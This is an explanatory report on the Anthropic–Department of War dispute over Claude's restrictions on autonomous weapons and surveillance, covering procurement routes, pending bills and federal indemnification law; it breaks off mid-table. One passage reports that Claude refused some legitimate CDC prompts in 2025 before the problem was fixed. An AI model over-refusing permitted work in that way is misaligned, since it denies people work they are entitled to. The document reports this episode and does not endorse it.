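# Can AI developers refuse government uses they judge unsafe, even when the government offers to bear the liability?

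## The dispute and the basic terms

Companies that train large AI models sell them to governments, businesses and the public, usually with conditions on use. The sharpest US conflict over such conditions so far has been between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025), also called the Pentagon. Claude is a large language model, a system that learns patterns from huge datasets, writes answers and, when it has access to other software, can carry out tasks on its own. In fall 2025 the Department demanded the right to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic conceded most points but refused to allow two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, a day after Anthropic publicly refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

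The case raises the general question of whether a developer can refuse a government use it judges unsafe when the government offers to carry the legal risk. A developer is a company that trains a frontier AI model and sells or licenses access to it. A safety determination is a developer's judgment that its model is not reliable or safe enough for a given use. The government's offer should largely address the concerns of a developer that mainly fears lawsuits, but it does not make the model less likely to pick the wrong targets.

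The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the fullest public account of the talks in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27 in Anthropic's suit against the Department. The court described no offer to bear liability. The two sides argued over permission, but a government in the Department's position could go further and offer to pay for failures.

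### From agreement to refusal

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic also received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The aim was to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with little instruction along the way.

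Anthropic did this work under a usage policy, a list of things customers agree not to do with the model. By January 2026 the version for the Department's platform partners was looser than the commercial one and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

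In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the Department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that all the Department's AI contracts include this kind of "any lawful use" clause. Starting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Department off Claude if it decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

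Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Department had many other vendors and none would hold a veto over it. At the end of the meeting, he gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the Department would name it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on security grounds. He warned that the Department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

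Anthropic refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree, and that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a security risk and the other treated its product as essential. He accepted that the Department could choose other contractors and promised a smooth handover.

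On February 27 Trump announced on Truth Social that every agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Department and others to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation on X and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. That same day OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its own Pentagon deal on the "all lawful purposes" standard. Anthropic sued. The district court held the government's measures unlawful in August, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation in September. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed that case as ongoing in November.

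### The reasons on each side

Anthropic's case against autonomous warfare was mostly about reliability. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company believed Claude could not do the task dependably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Language models sometimes produce output their makers did not intend, and the risk grows when a model acts with little or no supervision. In an email of January 15, Amodei told the Department that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from any wish to second-guess its operational expertise. The public statement was blunter, calling frontier systems "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Amodei did not rule out such weapons permanently. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department to make the systems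 more reliable, and that the Department had not accepted.

The case against mass surveillance was different because it was mainly about law and politics, although Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei argued that AI can assemble scattered records, each harmless alone, into a full picture of a person's life, and that the government is already allowed to buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. On this view, some surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would erode the purpose for which its founders set it up.

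The Department's central objection was about who makes operational decisions. In a post on February 27, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael gave a longer justification in a four-page memo of March 2, the only analysis behind the formal designation. Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms would constrain the Department beyond what the law requires, and that the company had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. Michael later explained that this referred to a negotiating session on December 4, at which Anthropic's leaders had said that the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. In the memo, Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and complained of the company's hostility in the press and of an executive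 who had questioned one military use of the model.

Some of these points are stronger than others. A commander in combat can't wait for a vendor to answer the phone, and if Michael's account of the December meeting is right, that was a real defect in Anthropic's offer. But the court found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. The fear of sabotage had less support, because Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model running on the Department's systems, and the government did not rebut that evidence. Amodei had also told the Department before February 27 that Anthropic had no objection to the use the executive had questioned.

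### Four ways to refuse

An unwilling developer's simplest option is to decline to sell, and few people dispute its right to do so in principle. Thayer (2026) criticized the August decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, but still accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may "decline its business". The main reason to doubt that this freedom is complete is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to prioritize orders needed for national defense.

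A developer can also sell a model under a contractual restriction, in which the customer promises not to use it for a listed purpose. Anthropic's two exceptions were only contractual, and the company could neither enforce them by technical means nor see what the Department was doing with Claude. If a customer breaks such a promise, the developer has to find out what happened, and the contract may not give it a useful remedy.

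Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. This model-level refusal takes effect at the moment of the request, regardless of what the contract permits, and it can misfire. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign that the agency thought the refusals were malicious or even careless. A developer that hosts the model on its own servers can add classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor use and can block it. OpenAI said it kept "full discretion" over such systems in its Pentagon deal. The monitor on Claude Gov could only record risk scores, which Anthropic could not read.

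Finally, a developer can stop supplying a customer that already has the model. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, contrasted this with a restriction on use. She wrote that termination removes the technology altogether, and that by the time a developer resorts to it, the use it objected to has already happened. She added that withdrawal may not be possible at all in national security work. The *Washington Post* had reported that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement. A developer's ability to withdraw a model also depends on where the model runs. A developer can switch off access to its own cloud, but Anthropic could not access the Department's systems, so withdrawal there would have meant ending the agreements and supplying no new models.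 In February 2026 Anthropic insisted on a contractual restriction and offered an orderly withdrawal if the Department would not accept it.

### How the government buys AI

How much a developer can use any of these options depends partly on the type of purchase. Most federal buying follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts. In an ordinary negotiated contract under those rules, an agency has wide room to bargain over usage rights, data and oversight, but the procedure is slow, and agencies often avoid it when they want AI quickly.

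The most common route is to buy AI as a commercial product. According to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), also by Tillipman, the regulation then limits the government's power to demand more than is customary in the market. A seller need not give an agency broader rights than it gives other customers, and its acceptable use policy is the starting point. This also applies when an agency adds an AI feature to office software it already licenses, because the terms of the older agreement carry over. A vendor's limits on government use are therefore a normal result of buying commercially. An agency can ask for broader rights, but the seller must agree and will often want something in return.

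Other transaction agreements fall outside the regulation. Congress first allowed them for defense research in 1989 and later extended them to prototypes and production. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes negotiators starting from a "blank sheet of paper". The Department's spending commitments through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. Anthropic described its July 2025 award as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement. Because no default terms favor either side, a developer can propose restrictions, the Department can propose "all lawful uses", and the outcome depends on which side wants the deal more.

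The developer may also have no direct contract for the use in question. A prime contractor contracts with the government and may build a developer's model into its own product, as the data company Palantir did when it put Claude into the Maven Smart System, a military platform on classified networks. The developer's rights may then be set out in a private agreement with the prime contractor, and the government's in another document. Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic's leadership had questioned a military use that, in his view, the company's contract with "our Prime contractor" clearly permitted. Such a developer may have to rely on the prime contractor to pass on and defend its restrictions.

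### Lawful, fit and insured

Indemnification is a promise by one party to pay another's losses or legal claims. Suppose a model misreads sensor data, a vehicle crashes, and the injured driver wins $5 million from the developer. If the government has indemnified the developer for that kind of claim, the government pays the $5 million and perhaps the legal costs. In everyday software deals, vendors often indemnify their customers, for instance against copyright suits. In both cases, indemnification only changes who pays after a failure, within the limits set by its wording.

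This makes it easier to separate three questions that the public argument over Anthropic tended to merge: whether a use is lawful, whether the product does the particular job reliably enough (fitness for use), and who pays if it fails. Indemnification resolves only the question of who pays.

Autonomous weapons show that a lawful use can still be unsafe. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires a design that lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet that standard by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then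 operates by itself. A fully autonomous weapon can therefore be lawful, and an "any lawful use" clause would cover it. The clause does not address the technical question of whether Claude could steer such a weapon without hitting the wrong people, and Congress has not legislated on how reliable the Department's AI models must be. An indemnity would determine who compensates whom after a mistaken strike, but it would not change the error rate.

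A use can also be fit but unlawful. For example, a model might be very good at compiling files on people the government has no legal authority to watch.

Legality and fitness overlap in places. The directive calls for a person to determine that the weapon will operate with appropriate care and in line with the law of war and weapon safety rules. It's hard to see how anyone could honestly determine that about a system they knew to be unreliable, so a bad enough failure of fitness can become a legal problem too. Anthropic's objection to surveillance fits these categories less well. The company mostly feared that Claude would do the job well, under laws written before such surveillance was possible. Neither better testing nor a government promise to bear the liability would address that concern.

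## Three answers to who should decide

People disagree about who should decide when a use is lawful and the government offers to pay for failures, but the developer still thinks the use is unsafe. The Department of War and its allies think the government should. Anthropic and some of its supporters think a developer can act on its own judgment of its product and decline. Several members of Congress would settle much of the question by statute rather than leave it to either party.

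### The government decides

This position rests on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, and Congress can refuse to fund the war, but the public has no comparable control over a software company. In his order of February 27, Trump accused Anthropic of forcing the Department to obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution"; four technology trade groups later quoted the order in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Thayer made Hegseth's argument against a vendor's veto more carefully, writing that "those most accountable to the American people", not profit-seeking corporations, should define the terms of war.

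Thayer objected to a company enjoying the benefits of a place inside military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The America First Policy Institute, where Thayer works, filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington appeals court. It argued that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology can create an operational risk even if the vendor doesn't intend sabotage. This is a better argument than the one in Michael's memo, because it doesn't depend on Anthropic meaning any harm. If an intelligence unit relies on a model for its daily work and needs it for something near the edge of the usage policy, the unit has to consult a lawyer even when the company has acted in good faith.

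Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, describe this worry as a loss of decision sovereignty, which they define as a state's ability to keep authority over six parts of any decision that AI supports: which outputs can inform which actions, which model handles which task, when to update or roll back a model, when it should refuse, what to log, and who gives final approval. They describe how a military can lose some of that control without anyone intending it. A supplier can build its own limits into a model's behavior or change the model in an update that the military cannot reverse. Its ability to withdraw can also give it bargaining power. The military may be unable to find out why a model refused a request, and over the years its staff may come to treat the supplier's limits as normal. Even if a person approved every strike, the state would still have lost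 some control, because the supplier had already shaped that person's options.

The paper is conceptual and promotes Wei and Shu's system design, so it explains how the problem could arise but doesn't show how often it does. Their remedy is milder than Hegseth's. They want militaries to treat commercial models as interchangeable parts inside a system that the state owns, and to check before buying that a mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy or left. A state that managed this would rarely need to force a supplier to sell.

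The government's side also argues that existing law sets the limits. Sean Parnell, a Department official, said in a statement carried by Newswav that the Department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is right, Anthropic's two exceptions added only a company's opinion about laws that courts and military lawyers already interpret.

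An offer to bear the liability would strengthen this case. Nobody made that argument in the Anthropic dispute, because the Department made no such offer that the court described. The argument would be that a seller cares what a buyer does with its product partly because the seller may suffer for it. Once the government takes on the lawsuits, the remaining disagreement is about whether a military use is wise, and the government has the better claim to judge that. It may also know things the developer doesn't. Suppose a model misidentifies 8 targets in 100 and the method troops use now misidentifies 12. A developer that has tested only its own model would judge it unsafe, while a commander who knows both error rates would see that it makes fewer mistakes than the current method.

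The word "lawful" is the weak point here. The Department can rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, without a vote in Congress. On June 5, 2026, Trump told it to do so. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), he gave the Department 90 days and also directed it to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. A developer that accepts "any lawful use" therefore agrees in advance to uses that nobody can yet list, under rules that its customer partly controls.

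Thayer's side can answer that every supplier sells under laws that might change, and that people who dislike a rule should vote, sue or lobby. This seems right for statutes, but it is less convincing for a directive that the customer can change alone after signing the contract. Even if accountability matters a great deal, it only justifies the Department in rejecting Anthropic's conditions and buying from someone else, and Anthropic accepted that the Department could do this. An official would need a further argument to compel the company to supply Claude, probably that the need was urgent and no adequate substitute existed.

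### The developer may refuse

Anthropic's lawyers claimed less in court than the word "veto" suggests. At the start of Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the Washington appeals court in April, they wrote that the Department may choose its contractors and negotiate its contract terms, and that the company "has never challenged that fundamental prerogative". Sellers have the same freedom, so a company that dislikes a proposed use can decline to sell. A refusal also binds only the company that makes it. Anthropic could try to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but it could not stop the Department from building them with another company's model.

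A refusal carries more weight when the developer knows something the customer doesn't, as Amodei said Anthropic did about Claude's failures. The developer can test a model in ways a customer can't, and it hears about mistakes from many kinds of users, while an agency mostly sees its own results. Good performance in one setting is also a poor guide to performance in another. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests the Maven Smart System identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow.

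Indemnification doesn't address this kind of objection, since people in a house targeted by mistake would die no matter who pays. It could even raise the risk slightly, because people who don't bear the cost of a failure tend to take less care to prevent it, which economists call moral hazard. A fully protected developer has less financial reason to keep fixing its model's faults. The government would have more reason to be careful, but only if the payments were large enough to notice in a defense budget of more than a trillion dollars.

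Government officials can reply that states impose risks on other people in every war, and that commanders answer for it under military and international law. Just Security agrees that this responsibility stays with people whether or not they use AI, but adds that it becomes harder to assign when flawed data, a wrong output and a hurried operator all contribute to a death. A commander's legal responsibility for a strike doesn't remove the developer's own reasons for staying out of it, just as a doctor can decline a lawful operation that another doctor is willing to perform.

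Many groups backed Anthropic in court, but they did not all defend its restrictions. By late April its supporters in the appeals court included employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity, retired senior military officers, the Cato Institute, Catholic moral theologians and 149 former judges. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) supported the surveillance restriction on its merits. In the brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), they argued that US agencies buy large amounts of sensitive data about Americans from commercial brokers, and that no statute stops them from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get. They also argued that intelligence agencies take a narrow view of the Constitution's protection for information that is public or that people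 have shared with a company, and that AI tools would let the government use this data to track people's movements, monitor their speech and profile them on a large scale. The two groups therefore called Anthropic's push for strict limits "critical". Their brief does not defend the weapons restriction.

TechNet and three other trade associations opposed only the punishment. They argued that the designation should be set aside mainly because it turned a dispute over contract terms into a security finding, bypassed procedures set by Congress, was so unclear in scope that contractors didn't know which products they had to rebuild, and raised free speech concerns. None of these reasons depends on whether Anthropic was right about autonomous weapons, and the associations could have filed much the same brief if the company had held out over price. They came closest to defending a right of refusal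 when they suggested that the government had tried to compel Anthropic to alter its "expressive product". That argument would protect a developer's choices whatever the reasons for them.

In the appeals court, Anthropic argued that the Department had skipped required steps, found no real supply chain risk, denied the company a fair chance to respond, and retaliated against protected speech. It did not argue the merits of its limits, and a company with a foolish usage policy could win on all four grounds.

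The most serious difficulty for the developer's position is that its arguments don't support both restrictions equally. Anthropic can claim special knowledge of how often Claude makes mistakes, but it has no comparable expertise on how much surveillance Americans should tolerate. On that question, its leaders are citizens with strong views and a valuable product. Also, few companies can build frontier models. If all of them wrote the same limit into their contracts, the government would have no other supplier, and a few executives would in effect have made law.

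Defenders of refusal can reply that this hasn't happened, and that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's standard when Anthropic would not. They can also reply that a company doesn't need expertise to decline work it thinks is wrong. Both replies are fair but limited.

Neither reply solves the surveillance problem, though. If the problem is that the law lets agencies buy what they would otherwise need a warrant to get, one company's refusal delays the harm until another company agrees, and only a change in the law would stop it.

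### Congress sets the limits

A contract between the Department and one company binds only those two parties, so it is a poor way to set national policy on weapons or surveillance. The Department can avoid one developer's limits by signing with a competitor. As Tillipman noted, a developer that withdraws its model acts too late to prevent the use that prompted the withdrawal. A statute would apply to the Department whichever company it bought from, and the legislators who wrote it would be accountable to voters.

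Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, blamed Congress for the lack of law. According to Newswav, she told officials at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing that they had "really no law" to guide them and added, "That's on us, on a bipartisan basis." On March 17, less than three weeks after Anthropic's refusal, she introduced the AI Guardrails Act. Her *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026) describes the act's bans on firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization, using AI to spy on Americans, and using AI to launch nuclear weapons.

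The weapons ban is looser than that description. According to Just Security, the bill forbids lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The Pentagon's existing standard is close to this and does not rule out fully autonomous weapons. The Secretary could also waive the ban in "extraordinary circumstances" of national security, provided the weapon made no more errors than trained human operators. This condition is unusual because it would make a test of fitness law. It uses the same comparison as the example of the commander with 8 errors in place of 12.

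Other Democratic senators followed in June with bills that differ in how much discretion they leave the Department. Kirsten Gillibrand's is the strictest on weapons. Her *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026) describes a general ban on developing or using autonomous weapons, with exceptions for semi-autonomous systems, non-lethal systems and supervised defenses such as those that intercept missiles. A more permissive bill from Chris Coons and Jack Reed would require that operators can monitor a weapon and shut it off, but would also direct the Department to maximize its use of AI. It would exempt some weapons from review if the Secretary judged them "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, people supervised them continuously, and Congress did not object.

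Senator Adam Schiff's bill concentrates on responsibility. *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026) describes a chain of command in which a designated commander has final say over the use of force. Just Security adds that the Department would have to test weapons in realistic conditions with civilians present, however it bought them, including through the other transaction agreements it uses to buy much of its AI. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill that two Democrats and a Republican introduced in July. For the bill's first five years, commanders would have to check any AI-generated target against a source that did not use AI.

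On surveillance, the bills only partly close the gap that the ACLU and CDT identified. Gillibrand would ban the use of AI to track or analyze individual Americans inside the country, except for cybersecurity and the protection of forces. Schiff would stop the Department from profiling people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, and from buying personal data when the purchase would break the bill's rules. But the bills apply to the Defense Department. The official purpose of the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), for example, is to limit the use of AI "by Department of Defense". The ACLU and CDT also worried about other agencies, including immigration authorities, which would be largely free to continue. Schiff's bill goes a little further than the rest because its prohibitions would cover the Department's intelligence and logistics support for other agencies.

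Gillibrand's bill would also give developers a legal duty to warn the government, while officials would decide how to respond. A frontier AI contractor would have to tell the Department within 72 hours if someone stole its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and within seven days if it found a material vulnerability or concerning behavior. This compromise is attractive when officials want to hear bad news, but it does little for a developer that has already warned them and lost the argument, which is what Amodei says happened to Anthropic.

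The proposals with the best chance of becoming law are in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defense policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 10 by 18 votes to 9. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the AI provisions largely follow the Coons-Reed bill and that the Republican majority accepted them into the base text. Commanders and operators would need to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or stop it. The Department would have to test systems in realistic conditions and keep a record of failures and near misses. The text would also ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons or to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment. It would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States as well, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic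 Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Just Security considers these bans stronger than Slotkin's because the Secretary could not waive them.

They would still not reproduce Anthropic's terms. A weapon that chooses its own targets while an operator watches and can switch it off would seem to satisfy the Senate text. Liang notes that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and that its surveillance provisions are less specific than those in the other Democratic bills. The House version would require less. It would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 with topics such as human responsibility, testing and training in mind, and leave most of the details to the Department.

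None of this had become law by late October. Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, after attaching an unrelated and contentious bill on voter eligibility. On July 14, the Senate had voted 50 to 46 to take up its own version, short of the 60 votes needed. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's text. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong limits. In the summer, Just Security had thought it highly likely that at least some of the provisions would become law in 2026, while Liang had thought their path uncertain.

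Critics attack the legislative route from both sides. The Pentagon, through Parnell, says it already complies with the limits Slotkin wants. From the other direction, González told Responsible Statecraft that it was "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation would "prohibit" the military's use of AI. González is partly right, because all the Senate bills would still allow most of the AI that affects civilians in war, including software that helps people find and choose targets, subject to testing and supervision. The sponsors can fairly answer that a rule with exceptions still binds the Pentagon more firmly than a policy it can rewrite in 90 days.

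Just Security sorted the safeguards in the Senate bills into five kinds: human judgment, operator competence, testing, monitoring and outright bans. For developers, a more basic limitation is that none of the five is a right to refuse. In *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), Senator Chris Coons complained about the treatment of Anthropic and condemned threats against companies that "balk at demands to perform illegal acts". But the Department had asked for lawful uses, and the main provisions that Coons's office listed don't protect a company that refuses them.

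### Where the three positions disagree

All sides accept that the Department can buy from someone else and that a company can, in principle, decline to sell. They disagree on a smaller set of questions, some factual and some legal.

One question is how much the law already forbids. Parnell called mass surveillance of Americans illegal, but the ACLU and CDT argued that agencies can lawfully buy the data that would make it possible. Both sides may be right, because they may mean different things by "mass surveillance." Parnell would be right if it means collecting Americans' communications without legal authority. The ACLU and CDT were also worried about software that combines records the government has bought legally. An "any lawful use" clause permits whatever falls outside the first definition, so a developer relying on Parnell's assurance would need to know which definition the Department's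 lawyers use.

They also disagree about who can better judge whether a model is fit for a use. The developer knows more about the model, and the Department knows more about the mission and about how well people do the same job without AI. Both sides could narrow this disagreement by running the model on realistic tasks and counting the errors.

The value of the government's offer to bear liability depends on whether people injured by a weapon could successfully sue the AI developer, a legal question the public debate barely addressed. If they could not, for example because of the government contractor defense, the offer removes a risk that was already small, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a concession that obliges the developer to give something back. If the developer does face serious claims, the offer is worth much more.

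Whether a usage term amounts to a veto depends largely on how easily the Department can replace the supplier. If Hegseth was right that there were many other vendors, Anthropic's terms were an inconvenience. But the six-month phase-out and the threat to compel supply suggest that at least some officials thought Claude would be hard to replace. Wei and Shu's advice to design for replacement would weaken the claim of a veto in future disputes, but it would not help a military that already depended on one model.

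The remaining disagreement is over what the government may do after a company says no. It could stop buying, as Anthropic invited it to, order the company to supply the model under the Defense Production Act, or exclude the company as a security risk. The argument from accountability gives no basis for distinguishing these responses, but they are legally different, and the two courts that have ruled on Anthropic's designations reached different results.

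New limits from Congress would reduce these conflicts but not end them. Suppose the Senate's text becomes law, and the Department wants to put Claude in a weapon that an operator can watch and shut off. The use is legal. Anthropic tests the system and concludes that it mistakes too many civilians for fighters. The Department disagrees and offers to pay for any claims. The statute would not settle whether Anthropic can still refuse.

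## What indemnification covers

An official who promises a developer that the government will pay any claims may have no legal power to do so. A federal agency can spend only what Congress has provided, and nobody can know in advance what future lawsuits will cost. A valid indemnity therefore needs a statute to authorize it, and the existing statutes cover less than a developer might assume.

### Why an agency can't simply promise to pay

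The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids federal officials to commit more money than Congress has appropriated, or to sign a contract for payment before the appropriation exists, unless another law allows it. An open-ended indemnity breaks this rule as soon as an official signs it, because the eventual bill could exceed any sum the agency has. By 1983 the Comptroller General, who heads GAO and rules on federal spending, had approved only one open-ended indemnity that no statute authorized.

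The Supreme Court's *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996) shows what can happen to a company without a written promise of indemnification. From 1964 to 1968 the government ordered Agent Orange, a herbicide it sprayed over Vietnam, from several manufacturers. It dictated the formula and told them to mark the drums with an orange band and nothing else that would identify the contents. Veterans who blamed the chemical for their illnesses later sued nine manufacturers, which settled for $180 million in 1984. Hercules paid about $18.8 million of this and the Wm. T. Thompson Company about $3.1 million. The two companies also spent more than $9 million in total on their defense.

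Both asked the government to reimburse them. Their contracts contained no written indemnity, so they had to show that the government had implicitly agreed to one. They argued that the government had guaranteed the formula by supplying it, and should bear the cost of its defects. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for six justices, replied that such a guarantee means only that a contractor who follows the specifications will be able to do the job. Thompson also argued that the government must have accepted the risk because it compelled production and knew more than the company about the hazards. The Court disagreed. It treated the Anti-Deficiency Act as strong evidence that no contracting officer would have made such a promise, and reasoned that Congress would not have needed detailed indemnity statutes if such promises could arise from the circumstances. Thompson's orders came under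 the Defense Production Act, but that law gives a company that obeys an order only some immunity from claims and no right to reimbursement.

Justice Stephen Breyer, in a dissent that Justice Sandra Day O'Connor joined, thought the companies deserved a chance to prove their case, partly because the indemnity rules of 1964 were much vaguer than the later ones. A developer could not use that argument today, because the rules now set out how to get an indemnity. Breyer also cited a 1943 opinion in which the Comptroller General accepted a promise capped at what a private insurer might have covered. The majority answered that the Act applies to capped promises too, although it did not say that all of them would be illegal. An agency might therefore be able to promise a fixed sum that it already has, but that would give a developer little protection against a very large judgment.

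A written promise to indemnify can remain enforceable for decades. DuPont built and ran an ordnance plant for the government during the Second World War and later faced cleanup costs under an environmental law that Congress passed in 1980. A trial court found that the government had agreed to indemnify the company but ruled that a forerunner of the Anti-Deficiency Act barred payment. Judge Michel reversed that ruling on appeal in *E.I. Du Pont De Nemours and Company, Inc. v. United States*, and DuPont won.

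### The 1958 law, step by step

The broadest authority for the government to promise to indemnify a contractor is Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958. It lets the president authorize defense agencies to make contracts without regard to other contracting laws when this would help national defense. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Extraordinary Contractual Actions* sets out the procedure for doing this. The General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), the government's central purchasing agency, kept all of these rules when it adopted a rewritten version of them in July 2025.

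To request indemnification, the contractor has to describe the "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks it wants covered, explain how the contract would expose it to them, and list its insurance, including limits, deductibles and exclusions. The contracting officer can deny the request. An officer who supports it forwards it to a higher official with several statements, including that the indemnity would help national defense, that the contractor is complying with the government's safety requirements, and that the risks could cost the contractor more than any financial protection it could reasonably get would cover.

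Only the head of the agency can approve the request. At the Department of War, that is Hegseth or the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force, so an assurance from an under secretary like Emil Michael would not be enough. The process can be slow. NASA's *Special procedures for unusually hazardous or nuclear risks*, for instance, requires contractors to apply six months before they want protection to start. Available appropriations do not limit an approved indemnity, and the usual requirement to notify Congress of commitments above $150 million does not apply.

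The regulation does not list the risks that count as unusually hazardous. The contractor and the agency agree on a definition and write it into the contract, and its wording largely determines how much protection the indemnity gives. A definition that covers only "explosion of munitions" would not protect a developer whose model sent a missile to the wrong house. The developer would need wording that covers the model's errors. To grant it, the Department would have to state formally that the use carries unusual hazards. The Department could do so without conceding that the model is unfit, since rocket fuel is hazardous and still works, but the statement would make it harder to dismiss the developer's concerns as political.

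The standard contract clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804*, covers third-party claims for death, personal injury and property damage, including reasonable legal costs. It also covers damage to the contractor's or the government's property. The government pays only for losses that insurance does not cover, excluding the contractor's deductible. A reduction in the contractor's coverage after approval does not increase the government's liability. The agency head must find the amount "just and reasonable" before the government pays, and the government may take control of the defense or settlement.

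The clause has an exclusion for willful misconduct or lack of good faith, but it applies only to the contractor's "principal officials", meaning directors, officers and managers who run substantially all of the business, all the work at one site, or a separate major operation. An engineer's carelessness would not trigger it. Even when the exclusion applies, the contractor loses protection only for the government's own claims against it and for damage to its own property, not for claims by injured outsiders.

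A prime contractor can pass its indemnity on to a developer working under it only with the contracting officer's written approval. An other transaction agreement has no default terms, so the developer would have to negotiate the protection term by term, and the Anti-Deficiency Act would still apply.

### Research contracts and terrorism

A separate 1956 statute lets the military departments indemnify contractors for unusually hazardous research and development. It covers only claims that arise directly from performing the research contract. A developer could use it for a dangerous field trial of a prototype, but it would probably not cover deaths after the Department puts the finished system into service.

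The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits what sellers owe when a terrorist attack leads to claims against them. If the Department of Homeland Security has designated a product as a qualified anti-terrorism technology, the act caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. A mistaken American airstrike is not an act of terrorism, so the cap would rarely help the maker of a targeting model, but it could matter for software that screens for threats. The Department of War also cannot use Public Law 85-804 to indemnify the seller of a product that qualifies or could qualify under the SAFETY Act, unless the Secretary finds the indemnity necessary for timely and effective military or intelligence work.

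These laws divide a loss differently. Suppose a developer's model steers an Army supply truck that leaves the base and hits a crowded bus, and a court orders the developer to pay $400 million. The developer's insurance pays up to $100 million after a $5 million deductible.

| Who pays | No indemnity | Public Law 85-804 clause |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $100 million | $100 million |
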